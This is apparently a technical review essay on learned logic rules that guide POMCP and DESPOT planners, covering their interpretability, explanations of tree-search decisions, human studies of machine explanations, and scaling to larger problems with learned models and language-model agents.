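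A program could do much of that work by using the simulator to rerun the search for each flagged decision. It would start from the same belief, run many more simulations, and compare the blocked action with the alternatives. If an unusual decision still came out best, that would be a reason to change the rule. In rocksample, the planner sampled 237 rocks below the fitted threshold with 2,048 simulations per decision and none with 32,768 or more. This suggests that many of its dangerous choices came from searching too little and that a longer search would reveal them.

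## Judging what the rules explain about a decision

Rerunning the search can show whether a flagged decision was a mistake, but a reviewer may also want to know why the planner made it. Meli and colleagues call their rules interpretable, which could mean that people can read them, that they describe what the planner usually does, that they explain one particular choice, or that they help somebody predict or correct the agent. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

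| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People can read the rules | Readers who did not build the system say which actions the rules suggest in a given situation, and a solver confirms their answers |
| The rules describe usual behaviour | In new runs, the rules suggest the actions the planner takes and few others |
| The rules explain a particular choice | Repeating the search without the rules shows whether they changed the choice |
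| The rules help people predict or correct the agent | People who have the rules do better than similar people who don't |

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, the rule "Always check the nearest rock" is easy to read, but a planner might do this only half the time.

### Reading the rules

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) states that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. Meli and colleagues make good use of this readability when they compare their learned rocksample rules with hand-written advice. The advice is to sample a rock with more "good" readings than "bad" ones, while the learned rule requires a probability of at least 90%. Both favour promising rocks, and Meli and colleagues conclude that they are similar.

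The two texts also show where the advice differs. If the sensor is right 80% of the time, the learned rule requires one more "good" reading than the hand-written advice. If the sensor is right only 60% of the time, the hand-written advice allows sampling at 60%, whereas the learned rule requires "good" readings to lead by six. Anyone who knows Bayes' rule can work this out from the two texts, but it would be very hard to work out from the weights of a neural network.

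However, even experts can misread a rule. Meli and colleagues describe their exit rules as applying when at least 25% of the rocks are *unsampled*, but the rules count the rocks that the rover *has* sampled. Before the rover takes its first sample, the condition in the description holds but the condition in the rules does not. Read literally, the battery and pocman rules also differ from their published descriptions. If the people who built the system make such mistakes, a test of readability has to compare readers' answers with a solver's output, not just ask readers whether the rules seem clear.

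### Diagnosing a failure from the text

The strongest case for reading the rules comes from those that Meli and colleagues learned from fewer traces. In POMCP, rules from 20% and 60% of the traces produced significantly lower returns than rules from 40%, so more data did not always produce better rules. The difference grew on larger grids. With more simulations, all three sets approached the return of the full-data rules, as expected from soft guidance. In DESPOT, the three sets produced similar returns with the informed upper bound. With the uninformed bound, the rules from 40% of the traces again did best of the three, and those from 60% did worst. The paper plots these returns as curves and does not discuss their numerical values.

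Meli and colleagues looked for the reason in the rules that choose a target:

```
% from 20% and from 60% of the traces
target(R) :- guess(R,V), not sampled(R), V <= 80.

% from 40% of the traces
target(R) :- dist(R,D), not sampled(R), D <= 0.
```

Under the first rule, a rock with a 5% chance of being good is a valid target, and the rules for moving then send the rover towards it. Meli and colleagues conclude that the rover picks up worthless rocks and loses 10 points for each. For DESPOT, they add that the 60% set suggests too many checks. It suggests checking a target whose chance of being good is at most 50%, while the limit in the 20% set is 30%. Every rock starts a run at 50%, so the 60% set suggests checking all of them at that point and the 20% set suggests none.

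This diagnosis is plausible and took no extra experiments. But the part about worthless rocks doesn't fit the sampling rule, which was the same in every subset. That rule requires the rock to be a target and its probability of being good to be at least 90%. In the 60% set, a rock can be a target only if that probability is 80% or below, so no rock can meet both conditions. (The set seems to have no other rule for targets, since the published distance of 57% from the full-data rules matches this one rule exactly.) If the rover reaches a rock, checks it and finds that it is certainly good, the rock stops being a target and no rule suggests sampling it.

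The rules from 60% of the traces may therefore have failed because they never suggest sampling, unless the program keeps a rock as its target after choosing it. This would hurt DESPOT most, because its default policy takes only suggested actions. Without sampling, that policy earns nothing from rocks and gives a very low lower bound. The published distance for the 20% set fits a second target rule based on how close the rock is. With such a rule, the rover could sample a good rock it was standing on, which might explain why this set did better than the 60% set in DESPOT.

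The rules from 40% of the traces also have a gap, because two of them can never apply. A rock is a target only when the rover is standing on it, but the rules for moving east and west require the target to be at least one cell away in that direction. This set's advantage may come partly from the fact that it provides less guidance and leaves more of the route to the planner.

Removing the condition `V <= 80` from the 60% set would help to decide between the two explanations. Every unsampled rock would then be a target. The rover would still pursue worthless rocks, so the return should stay low if Meli and colleagues' explanation is right. But the rules could now suggest sampling, so the return should rise if the other explanation is right. Readable rules make this experiment easy to design, but someone would still have to run it to see how the return changes.

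Meli and colleagues also knew which sets had failed before they looked for a reason. Every set contains something odd, including the better 40% set, whose exit rule suggests leaving when an unsampled rock is probably good. A reader who had expected that set to fail could have cited this rule as the reason. The explanation would be more convincing if readers who had not seen the returns could rank the three sets correctly. A reader guessing at random would get the order right one time in six, so the test would need several groups of rule sets or many readers.

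### Describing what the planner usually does

The main evidence that the rules describe the planner's behaviour is their coverage, which has unresolved problems and was measured on the same decisions that ILASP learned from. A better test would use new runs and report how often the rules suggest the action the planner took and how many actions they suggest at a time. The second number matters because a pocman rule that suggests three of the four directions would agree with 75% of random moves.

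How well the rules describe behaviour also depends on the planner and setting, so their agreement with the planner's decisions would have to be measured again for each. ILASP learned the rocksample rules from the better runs of unguided POMCP. Once the rules guide POMCP, they change the behaviour they were meant to summarise. DESPOT uses the same rules but produced none of the traces they were learned from, so rules that describe the training runs very well could still describe DESPOT poorly on a 24 × 24 grid.

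### A rule can match a choice without causing it

With soft guidance, POMCP still chooses the action with the highest average return. It can choose an action the rules don't suggest, and a rule that suggests the chosen action may have made no difference. The next two decisions use the full-data rocksample rules, with the same rewards and discount factor as the earlier example of the rover's detour. The values assume the best possible actions afterwards, which POMCP approaches as it runs more simulations.

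In the first decision, the rover has sampled nothing and can leave in four moves east. Rock 1 is one cell to the east and has a 2% chance of being good. The other rocks are just as unlikely to be good, and they are far away. Rock 1 qualifies as a target despite its low probability because it is within one cell, so the rules suggest both moving east and checking it. The planner chooses to move east.

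The rover drives east over rock 1 and leaves, for a return of $10 \times 0.95^3$, or about 8.6. Checking the rock first would be worth at most 8.3, and going north first about 8.1. Moving east would still be worth 8.6 without the rock, so the rule suggests the right action but wrongly makes it look as if the rover is heading for the rock.

In the second decision, the rover is again four moves from leaving, but it has already sampled one of four rocks. Rock 2 is two cells north and has a 95% chance of being good. Rocks 3 and 4 are far away and have a 10% chance each. Rock 2 is too far away to be a target under the distance condition, and its chance of being good is too high for the condition that requires 70–80%, so the rules don't suggest going north. They suggest leaving, because a quarter of the rocks have been sampled and an unsampled one is unlikely to be good.

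Going north twice, sampling rock 2 and then leaving is worth

$$0.95^2 \times 9 + 0.95^6 \times 10 \approx 15.5$$

where 9 is the expected reward for sampling a rock at 95%. Leaving at once is worth 8.6. The move east itself is worth about 14.0, because the rover could still turn back for the rock. With enough simulations, POMCP goes north and overrules the only suggestion it has. With very few, the head start could still send it east, and then the rule really would be part of the explanation.

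A faithful explanation has to report which rules fired and for which rocks, the estimated values of the actions, and what the planner would have done without the rules. For these two decisions, it would contain the following:

| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Action | East | North |
| Rules that fired | East and check, because rock 1 is within one cell | Leave, because rocks 3 and 4 are poor |
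| Estimated values | East 8.6, check rock 1 at most 8.3, north 8.1 | North 15.5, east 14.0 |
| Choice without the rules | East | North |

The last row takes care to obtain because POMCP samples at random and can choose differently when it searches the same belief twice. A program would have to run the search many times with the rules and many times without them. If the rover went north in 95 of 100 searches with the rules and 96 without them, the rules made no clear difference. If it went north in 60 with them and 96 without, the rules often led the planner to a worse action.

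Turning off every rule also weakens the whole search. POMCP needs far more simulations without rules, so its choice might change just because it searched too little. The program could instead remove only the head start that one rule gives an action at the root. That would isolate the rule's direct effect on the choice but miss its influence on later moves and rollouts. A careful explanation would include both comparisons.

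Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a similar problem in systems such as AlphaGo, where a neural network guides a tree search. People can easily give these systems knowledge, such as the rules of a game, but get little explanation of their decisions. Chiatti and colleagues call this an interfacing asymmetry and attribute the opacity to the neural network. In POMCP with learned rules, the rules that guide the search are readable, but the asymmetry remains because the choice of action still depends on averages over thousands of simulations.

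### Tests with people

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three levels of machine learning. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises them, a weak learner improves its predictions with data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also explains its results so that people become measurably better at the task than they would by studying the data themselves. ILASP is a strong learner because it produces rules, but it is ultra-strong only if those rules improve people's performance in this way.

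*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a relational concept, which describes how things are connected, from examples alone, but they could apply a definition learned by an ILP system to new cases. *Inductive logic programming at 30* cites this study right after claiming that people can easily read logic programs. The result is narrower than that claim because it shows that people could use one kind of learned definition and doesn't cover long sets of interacting rules.

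Later studies by some of the same researchers measure the benefit as the difference between two groups' average scores. One group studies the examples and the other studies the machine's explanation, and then both solve new problems. If the first group scored 55% and the second 70%, the benefit would be 15 percentage points. The difference can also be negative, if the second group scores lower than the first.

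*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) found that explanations of a winning strategy for a simple game could either improve or harm people's performance. The explanations, in text and pictures, came from learned logic programs. They harmed performance when the program covered more possibilities than a person could take in and offered no shortcuts for executing it. The paper concludes that a learned theory can help people only if it is short and simple to execute.

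That condition is hard to meet for the rocksample rules. They consist of twelve statements, counting the two weak constraints, and a person applying them by hand has to work out the targets before using any of the rules for moving. With eight rocks, this means checking each rock's distance and probability, then ranking the rocks that qualify. The single pocman rule is much shorter, but it often allows several directions, so it would only help a little in predicting the next move.

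*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood more when they learned simple concepts before complex ones. Some participants rediscovered divide-and-conquer strategies, which solve a problem by splitting it into smaller parts. Machine-learned explanations also helped people adapt their strategies and perform better. For rocksample, this suggests teaching people what a target is before showing them the rules that depend on it.

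*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations. An ILP system learned a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Language models then translated the learned programs into plain English, and people checked the translations for errors before using them.

The strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from the other four provides one bit of information, compared with about 0.54 bits for a test that separates one from the other seven. Choosing which rock a rover should check is similar, but rewards and travel time also matter.

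Ai and her co-authors recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. That left 40 who learned on their own, 62 who received the language models' explanations and 42 who received short explanations written by experts. All three groups got visual feedback while learning. They then answered 15 questions, five each on circuits, a similar problem with water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The score for each answer depended on how much information the chosen test would provide.

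The explanations made no significant difference in any of the three domains, with p-values of 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists. With groups of 40 and 62, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large general improvement than against a small one.

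Among the 56 participants who did best on their first question, those with the experts' explanations did significantly better on circuits than those who learned on their own (p = 0.046). Those with the language models' explanations did not do significantly better (p = 0.75), even though language models acting as judges had rated explanations of this kind above hand-written templates. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision rule, while the language models' were longer. This fits the earlier finding about short theories, but the analysis was exploratory, and the 56 people were split across three groups.

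None of these studies asked people to use rules from a POMDP planner, and none of the five groups of experiments by Meli and colleagues involved human readers. A suitable test would show participants belief states from new rocksample runs and ask them to predict the next action. One group would get only past decisions, another would also get the rules, and a third would get the rules with the planner's estimated values. If the third group did much better than the second, the rules alone would omit something important. Some of the problems should resemble the first decision above, where a participant might predict the correct action but wrongly expect the rover to sample the rock.

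Whether people can correct the agent needs a separate test. Researchers could give people a rule set with a known error, such as targets that the rover can never sample, and ask them to repair it. The rover's return after the repair would show whether they had found the problem. A comparison group would have only the returns and some recorded runs.

### Explanations from the search tree

Since the simulations determine the choice, the search tree is a natural source of explanations. *Enabling MCTS explainability for sequential planning through computation tree logic* (An et al., 2024) uses formal logic to answer questions about the tree. Computation tree logic describes branching futures, with operators for what happens on some path or on every path. In rocksample, a user might ask whether every path that starts by going north eventually leaves the grid. The program can check this against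 the recorded tree, but "every path" covers only the futures that the planner simulated, so the answer would miss a rare disaster that never came up in the search.

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, say that logic-based explainers of this kind need experts to define question types, logical templates, domain variables and scoring functions. Even a small change to the problem can mean redoing some of this work. The Verona method similarly needs somebody to define the atoms. In both approaches, these definitions make it possible to state precisely what a claim about the agent means.

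In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) explain MCTS using statistics that some versions of it already collect to improve their play. Their program picks the most informative of these statistics and inserts them into prepared sentences. These versions of MCTS need no knowledge of a particular game, and the program works in a system with more than 1,400 games.

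In one position in Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five stones in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates. According to the explanation, the choice was based on a second statistic rather than the win estimate. This statistic scores a move by the results of simulations in which it was played, even if other moves came first. It guided the search towards the chosen move, much as a rule's head start does in POMCP.

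The Gomoku explanation is a useful model because it makes clear that the most obvious number was not the reason for the move. A similar program for rocksample could report that the planner moved east only because a rule had raised that action's starting value. One of the rejected Gomoku moves had an estimated 100% chance of winning, but the explanation omits how many simulations produced that estimate. There were probably very few, since the planner ran 4,671 simulations for 221 moves and used 1,111 of them on the chosen one. Without that count, a reader could wrongly conclude that the program had passed up a certain win. Kowalski and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and did not test it with users.

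Lu and colleagues use a language model to explain decisions, instead of fixed sentences or logical templates. The system saves the search tree and finds the part a question refers to. If that part has too few simulations, the planner runs more from there. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, average values and risks. This lets users ask why the agent rejected an action that the original search had barely explored.

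However, the extra simulations can produce an explanation that doesn't match the planner's actual reason for its choice. Suppose the planner simulated going north only three times, got poor results and moved east. If 1,000 further simulations show that north was better, the correct explanation is that the planner chose east because it had searched too little. An explainer can't work this out from the expanded tree alone, so it also needs the original counts. For POMCP, this would mean saving the tree before each move, because the planner normally discards most of it.

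Lu and colleagues tested their system with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The language model identified the type of question correctly in 18 cases and the action in 15. Fifteen of the final answers passed all the checks, but the checks tested only whether an answer mentioned the required evidence, not whether it used that evidence correctly.

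The paper's sample answer illustrates the difference. It says the agent rejected moving down because of a high risk of 34.1%, but later gives the risk of moving down as 78.4% and the risk of the chosen move, left, as 58.4%. If 34.1% were correct, moving down would have been safer than the action the agent took. The answer also leaves out one of the four possible moves without explanation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the missing action and say they still need to run user studies. A simple program could catch the contradictory figures by comparing every number in an answer with the saved tree.

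Lu and colleagues' test and Kowalski and colleagues' examples both use problems in which the agent can see the full state. In POMCP, an explanation also has to cover what the agent doesn't know. The planner already has the information for this, because each simulation starts from a particle in which every rock is either good or bad. A program could therefore split the results for an action by a rock's hidden value and describe the groups with atoms like those in the rules.

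For the second rocksample decision, going north and sampling rock 2 without another check returns about 16.4 if the rock is good and −1.7 if it is bad. Leaving at once returns 8.6 either way. A user can see from these three numbers that going north pays off only if rock 2 is good, and that it is better than leaving on average when the chance of a good rock is above about 57%. If the rover checks the rock again on arrival, this threshold drops to about 15%, so the explanation should also include the planned steps after the first move. The learned rule for leaving gives none of this information because its conditions don't mention rock 2.

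## Moving to larger and less tidy problems

Most results so far come from small simulated worlds with predefined atoms, an exact simulator and a short list of actions. On larger problems, learning or running the rules can take too long, and there may be no suitable atoms or simulator. Researchers have worked on each of these obstacles, but usually separately and often with planners other than POMCP.

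### Running the rules quickly

Calling an ASP solver at every new node nearly tripled the time per decision in 2023. Mazzi and colleagues removed most of the extra time by writing the rules as ordinary conditions in the planner's code. The solver version has one advantage, since its rules sit in a separate text file that the planner reads when it runs. A user who wants the rover to leave after sampling half the rocks instead of a quarter only has to change one number in each of the two exit rules. In the coded version, the user has to find the matching conditions in the program, edit them and recompile it.

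Rewriting the rules also creates a second copy, which can disagree with the first. For example, a programmer might rank rocksample targets by distance first, as the published description does, while the solver ranks them by probability first. Anyone who read the rule file to understand the coded planner would then misunderstand it. A small translator that generates the code from the rule file would avoid this problem, and it would be fairly easy to write because most of the rocksample rules only compare features with numbers.

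Storing the solver's answers might work just as well. In the 2023 planner, the atoms below the root depend only on the rover's position and on which rocks it has sampled. A 12 × 12 grid with four rocks has 144 positions and 16 possible sets of sampled rocks, or 2,304 combinations. The planner called the solver about 125,000 times per run, so it must have solved each case more than 50 times on average. Storing the answers would reduce this to at most 2,304 calls plus one for each real decision, which would take less than a second of solver time. The 2024 planner also uses the root's beliefs at deeper nodes, so it would have to clear the stored answers after every real observation.

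Neither remedy removes all the overhead of using rules, because the planner still has to compute the atoms and test the conditions. Those two steps alone made simulations several times slower in the 2024 planner, which had no solver.

### Searching for longer rules

Learning takes place before the agent acts, so it can be slower, but the number of candidate rules grows much faster than the problem does. Suppose a rule for sampling can use two features, such as a rock's probability and its distance, and that each feature has ten possible thresholds. Each threshold can be an upper or a lower limit, so there are 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 possible conditions. A rule with up to three conditions can combine them in

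$$\binom{40}{1}+\binom{40}{2}+\binom{40}{3} = 40 + 780 + 9{,}880 = 10{,}700$$

ways. The next table shows what happens with a third feature or with finer thresholds.

| Features | Thresholds per feature | Up to 2 conditions | Up to 3 conditions | Up to 4 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 820 | 10,700 | 102,090 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,830 | 36,050 | 523,685 |
| 2 | 100 | 80,200 | About 10.7 million | About 1.06 billion |

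Many of these rules are pointless, such as one that requires a probability of at least 60% and also at least 70%. A learner can discard those early, but it also has to search through sets of rules. The 10,700 candidates in the first row form about 57 million pairs.

The Verona researchers limited the length of the rules and learned those for each action separately, which kept the number of candidates to about 29,500 in rocksample and 4,700 in the battery domain. In 2023, ILASP took about 420 seconds to learn the longest rocksample rules and 45 seconds to learn the longest battery rule, although rocksample had fewer than a third as many examples. Some of the extra time went on weak constraints, which the battery rules don't have. Finer thresholds would slow learning more than any other change, and they would often add nothing. If the recorded beliefs are only ever 50%, 80% or 94%, thresholds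 of 60% and 70% separate them in the same way.

FastLAS, an ILP system built for larger searches, takes advantage of this kind of redundancy. Instead of starting from a full list of candidates, it uses the examples to construct a smaller set of rules that still contains a best solution. Popper, another such system, removes whole groups of candidates after each failure. Suppose it tries this rule:

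```
sample(R) :- guess(R,V), V >= 50.
```

If the rule suggests a rock that the agent should not sample, every looser version, such as `V >= 40`, will suggest it too, so Popper can rule out all of those versions without testing them. If a rule misses a rock that the agent should sample, every stricter version will also miss it.

This reasoning is safest when the examples are correct. A planner's traces contain mistakes and arbitrary choices between equally good moves, so even a good rule will fail on some of them. A learner that rejected every rule after one failure would soon have no rules left. A learner for noisy examples has to weigh failures against each other, so it can prune less. The basic forms of FastLAS and Popper don't learn weak constraints, so ranking the rocksample targets would still require ILASP.

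### Where the vocabulary comes from

A faster learner still can't use a feature that nobody has defined. Predicate invention is the attempt to let the learner add its own. If nobody had supplied the `target` atom for rocksample, for example, a learner might produce something like this:

```
p1(R) :- dist(R,D), D <= 1, not sampled(R).
p1(R) :- guess(R,V), 70 <= V, V <= 80, not sampled(R).
east  :- p1(R), delta_x(R,D), D >= 1.
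```

The new symbol shortens the whole rule set. Six of the learned rocksample rules depend on `target`, and a rock can become a target in two ways, so writing out the conditions would turn those six rules into twelve. But the learner must now search for a definition and its uses together. With 10,700 possible definitions and 10,700 possible rules that use one, there are more than 114 million combinations.

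Invented symbols are also harder to read. The name `p1` means nothing, so a person has to study the symbol's definition and choose a better name. "Target" would be a natural but misleading choice, because the definition covers any unsampled rock within one cell, even one with only a 2% chance of being good. A name like "near or promising" would be clumsier but more accurate. A reader who accepts the wrong name may misread every rule that uses it.

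Learned grounding is a different task, in which people choose the symbols and a neural network learns to recognise when each one is true. In rocksample, the feature map calculates `guess(1,70)` from particles whose contents the planner already knows. A robot with a camera has only pixels, so the network has to decide whether an image shows that the robot is holding a block. The symbols' names stay readable, but the network may not use them as people do. For instance, it might report that the robot is holding a block whenever the block is missing from the picture. This would work in training if held blocks were the only ones out of sight, but would fail when a box hid a block that the robot wasn't holding.

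### Learning what actions do from incomplete images

POMCP also needs a simulator, and nobody has one for a new warehouse or kitchen. NeSyAM, the system in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026), learns one part of the simulator, the effects of actions, together with the grounding. It receives a series of images, the action taken after each image, and a complete symbolic description of the final state. People supply the predicates and the names of the actions.

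For each action and predicate, NeSyAM learns the probabilities of four roles. In a world of toy blocks, picking up a block makes `holding` true, so `holding` has the role "add". The block must be on the table before the action and is not there afterwards, so `onTable` has the role "delete". The other roles are "precondition", for a predicate that must be true before the action and stays true, and "not involved". The roles are the same for every block, so an example with block A also helps the system learn about block B.

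The roles determine how a predicate changes. Let $p_A$, $p_D$, $p_P$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities of "add", "delete", "precondition" and "not involved". The probability that the predicate is true after the action is

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{p_A}{p_A+p_N} & \text{if it is false now} \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_N+p_P}{p_N+p_P+p_D} & \text{if it is true now} \end{cases}$$

Each case leaves out the impossible roles. A predicate that is false now can't be a precondition of an action that succeeds, and the system assumes an action never adds something already true. If $p_A$ is 0.7 and the other three are 0.1 each, a false predicate becomes true with probability 0.7/0.8, or about 88%.

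To learn these probabilities, NeSyAM estimates the first state from the first image and samples complete sequences of states that follow from the recorded actions. It favours sequences that match the later images and the final description. Suppose the robot picks up block A while its gripper is out of view, then places A on block B. No image shows the robot holding A, but the final description puts A on B. A sequence in which the robot never held A would be unlikely to end that way. ROSAME-I, an earlier system, interprets each image separately and then compares neighbouring images, so a hidden gripper in one image can cause errors about both the step before it and the step after it.

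Kikaj and colleagues tested both systems on six domains, including toy blocks, sliding tiles and parcel deliveries. The domains have 191 action-predicate pairs, and the predicate matters to the action in 90 of them. The last column of the table shows the totals minus the published figures for those 90 pairs.

| Images | System | Relevant roles correct, out of 90 | Unrelated pairs correct, out of 101 |
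|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | NeSyAM | 90.0 | 28.3 |
| Complete | ROSAME-I | 87.0 | 96.3 |
| Random parts hidden | NeSyAM | 88.3 | 36.3 |
| Random parts hidden | ROSAME-I | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | NeSyAM | 89.3 | 24.3 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | ROSAME-I | 68.0 | 59.0 |

NeSyAM identifies almost every predicate that matters, even when parts of the images are hidden. But it also gives a role to most of those that don't, because the traces contain only successful actions. If the lights were on every time a robot picked up a cup, the traces can't show whether the robot needed them. Kikaj and colleagues suggest adding a built-in preference for "not involved", or using traces in which the unrelated predicates are sometimes false.

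These mistakes could be serious for a planner. A false precondition makes a possible action look impossible, and running more simulations won't correct this because they all use the same model. Leonetti and colleagues had the same problem with doors that their robot wrongly believed to be closed, so they wrote optimistic defaults. NeSyAM's errors are pessimistic. Kikaj and colleagues didn't test their models in a planner, so how much these errors would affect planning is unknown.

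The results on larger problems are more encouraging. Going from five blocks to eight raised the number of basic facts from 36 to 81. NeSyAM still found all 18 relevant roles, while ROSAME-I's count fell from 18 to about 8, even though every image was complete. NeSyAM's training time rose from 31 minutes to 56. In a test with five blocks and parts of the images hidden, NeSyAM did as well with two sampled sequences as with 256, and took less than half the time.

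The tests are easier than real camera footage because the first image is always complete, the final state is fully described, and no image is missing altogether. When the experimenters hid the parts relevant to an action, the mask's position also revealed which objects the action involved. The evaluation covers the roles of the predicates but not how accurately the network reads each image, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts like the one with the missing block. Someone would also still have to supply the rewards to plan with POMCP.

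### Simulators written by a language model

Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, try to learn the whole model. They have a language model write four short programs, for the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. Together these provide everything POMCP needs from a simulator, but the experiments use a different planner, which searches directly over beliefs and penalizes unlikely observations and, in the robot tests, uncertainty.

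The language model receives a description of the problem, the definitions of its states, actions and observations, and examples from ten demonstrations by people. After it writes a program, a test runs the program many times and checks whether it ever produces the recorded outcomes. The language model then sees examples that the program failed to produce and tries to repair it, up to 25 times. The method tends to repair the most promising versions but sometimes tries others. It keeps the program with the highest coverage:

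$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{D}|} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y_i \mid x_i) > 0\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the recorded data, $x_i$ is a situation and $y_i$ is what happened in it. A program covers a record if it assigns the outcome a nonzero probability, so coverage is a weaker requirement here than for a logical rule.

The tiger problem, where listening is right 85% of the time, shows the weakness of this measure. A program in which listening is always right would fail on every record of a wrong reading, and the language model would have to repair it. But a program in which listening is right only 50% of the time covers every record, just as the correct one does. Under that program, listening would never change the agent's belief, so the agent could find the treasure only by luck. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours programs that are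 too broad. They tried measures that compare probabilities, but found that these overfitted more and gave the language model less useful feedback.

The method matched or beat every alternative on tiger, rocksample and five small grid worlds. The alternatives included a language model that chose actions directly, a policy copied from the demonstrations, and a model built by counting outcomes. The copied policy and the counting model could not handle starting positions outside the demonstrations. The language model that chose actions directly did well on some problems, such as rocksample, but often got stuck in loops or ignored obstacles on others.

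Both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience were useful. An agent that learned only from demonstrations walked into lava because no person had shown it what happens there. An agent that learned only from its own experience started with random actions, so it rarely used the key in a world with a locked door. After each run, the full method added the new data and repaired its programs.

In rocksample, the programs covered at least 99% of the records that the language model had not seen. But the problem has been in published papers since 2004 and may have been in the language model's training data, which makes the result less impressive. Curtis and colleagues changed the grid worlds partly to avoid this, and the results there are more mixed. In the world with the locked door, the program for the starting state covered 88% of the training records but only 24% of the others. If a program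 never produces the true starting state, the agent's belief omits that state, much as Zhang and Stone's robot had no state for a student whose registration was missing.

The method also worked on a real robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with a camera on its arm, which had to find an apple. The apple was always on one of three cabinets in a small room, or on one of five round tables in a large lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture. The learned program correctly predicted which type of furniture the apple would be on, so the robot had fewer places to search. A robot that considered every unseen place equally likely found the apple in all ten runs in the small room and in eight of ten in the lobby. In the small room, then, the learned program could only make the search faster, and Curtis and colleagues report that it did. An apple on a chair would have been a harder test, because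 the program had been learned only from examples with apples on cabinets.

The main obstacle to wider use is that the method requires the hidden states to be known after each run. The robot meets this requirement when it finds the apple. For a rover, somebody would have to reveal the value of every rock, including those it never visited. People also have to define what a state contains, so the vocabulary problem remains. In addition, all states and actions are discrete.

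A similar loop could write rules for acting. A language model could propose an ASP rule from a list of atoms, and a program could test it on recorded decisions and return the failures to the model. This would avoid listing every candidate rule, and the model might suggest a missing feature, such as a count of earlier checks. The test should also penalise rules that suggest too many actions, because a rule that suggests every action would otherwise agree with every decision. If the recorded decisions came from planning in a faulty learned simulator, the rules could reproduce the consequences of its errors.

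### Continuous actions and several agents

Curtis and colleagues restricted Spot to fixed turns and moves in four directions. Finer control produces too many actions for an ordinary search. An arm with six joints and only ten positions per joint has a million poses. UCT tries every action at a node once before repeating any, so a planner with 32,768 simulations would never try the same pose twice at that node.

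Planners for continuous problems, such as POMCPOW, begin with a few randomly chosen actions and add others as the number of simulations grows. Rules could guide the choice of actions. If a rule suggested headings between 80 and 100 degrees, the planner could draw most of its new actions from that range. It would still have to draw some from outside the range, because otherwise it could never correct a bad rule. ASP works with whole numbers, so the atoms would still have to round the angles, but the planner could choose any angle within the range.

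Adding agents also multiplies the number of actions. One rover in the eight-rock problem has 13 actions, two have 169 combinations and three have 2,197. Applying the same rules to each rover separately would keep the rule set small, but two rovers might head for the same rock. A condition such as `not claimed(R)` would prevent this if the rovers can communicate. If they can't, each has to estimate what the other has seen and where it is going, and the atoms would have to describe those estimates too. A rule would be as easy to read as before, but checking whether it was applied correctly would require information from both rovers.

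### Agents that plan in text

Language-model agents avoid some of these difficulties because they work with text, and the language model can stand in for the missing simulator. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) combines such an agent with a symbolic memory and planning by simulation. The memory is a knowledge graph, a collection of three-part statements such as "apple 1, at, side table 1". After every action, the language model turns the new observation into statements and removes outdated ones from the graph. If the agent walks from a cabinet to the fridge, "you, at, fridge 1" replaces "you, at, cabinet 1".

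The agent usually acts without planning. It retrieves the statements relevant to its task, and the language model proposes an action. The model then judges five times whether the action fits the task, and the agent takes the action if at least four answers are yes. After three rejections, the agent starts to plan.

The planner keeps six particles, each an imagined future with its own copy of the graph. For each particle, the language model chooses an action, predicts the observation, updates the graph and then judges whether the step made progress. Particles that made progress get a weight of $e$ (about 2.72), and the others get a weight of 1. The planner draws six new particles in proportion to these weights and repeats the process. At the end, it picks one of the surviving particles at random and carries out the first action in its plan.

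Suppose two of the six particles made progress. Each of them has a 29% chance of selection in every draw, while each of the others has about 11%. A particle that made no progress therefore has a roughly even chance of being selected at least once. Keeping some of these particles is useful because the language model's judgement may be wrong, and a good plan can include steps that don't look like progress.

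POMCP's particles represent a belief by differing about the present state, whereas all six particles in NeSyFS start from the same graph, which records facts without probabilities. The graph can show that the agent hasn't found the egg, but not that the egg is more likely to be in the fridge than in the cupboard. That kind of uncertainty enters only through the language model's predictions, and nobody has checked whether these predictions follow any consistent set of probabilities.

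Xu and Fekri tested the agent on household tasks (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld), all in text. The table gives success rates with GPT-5. ReAct is a simple method in which the model reasons in words before each action and keeps the whole history in its context.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Best of five earlier methods | NeSyFS |
|---|---|---|---|
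| ALFWorld | 78.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| WebShop | 38.7% | 41.2% | 63.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 35.5% | 42.7% | 69.4% |

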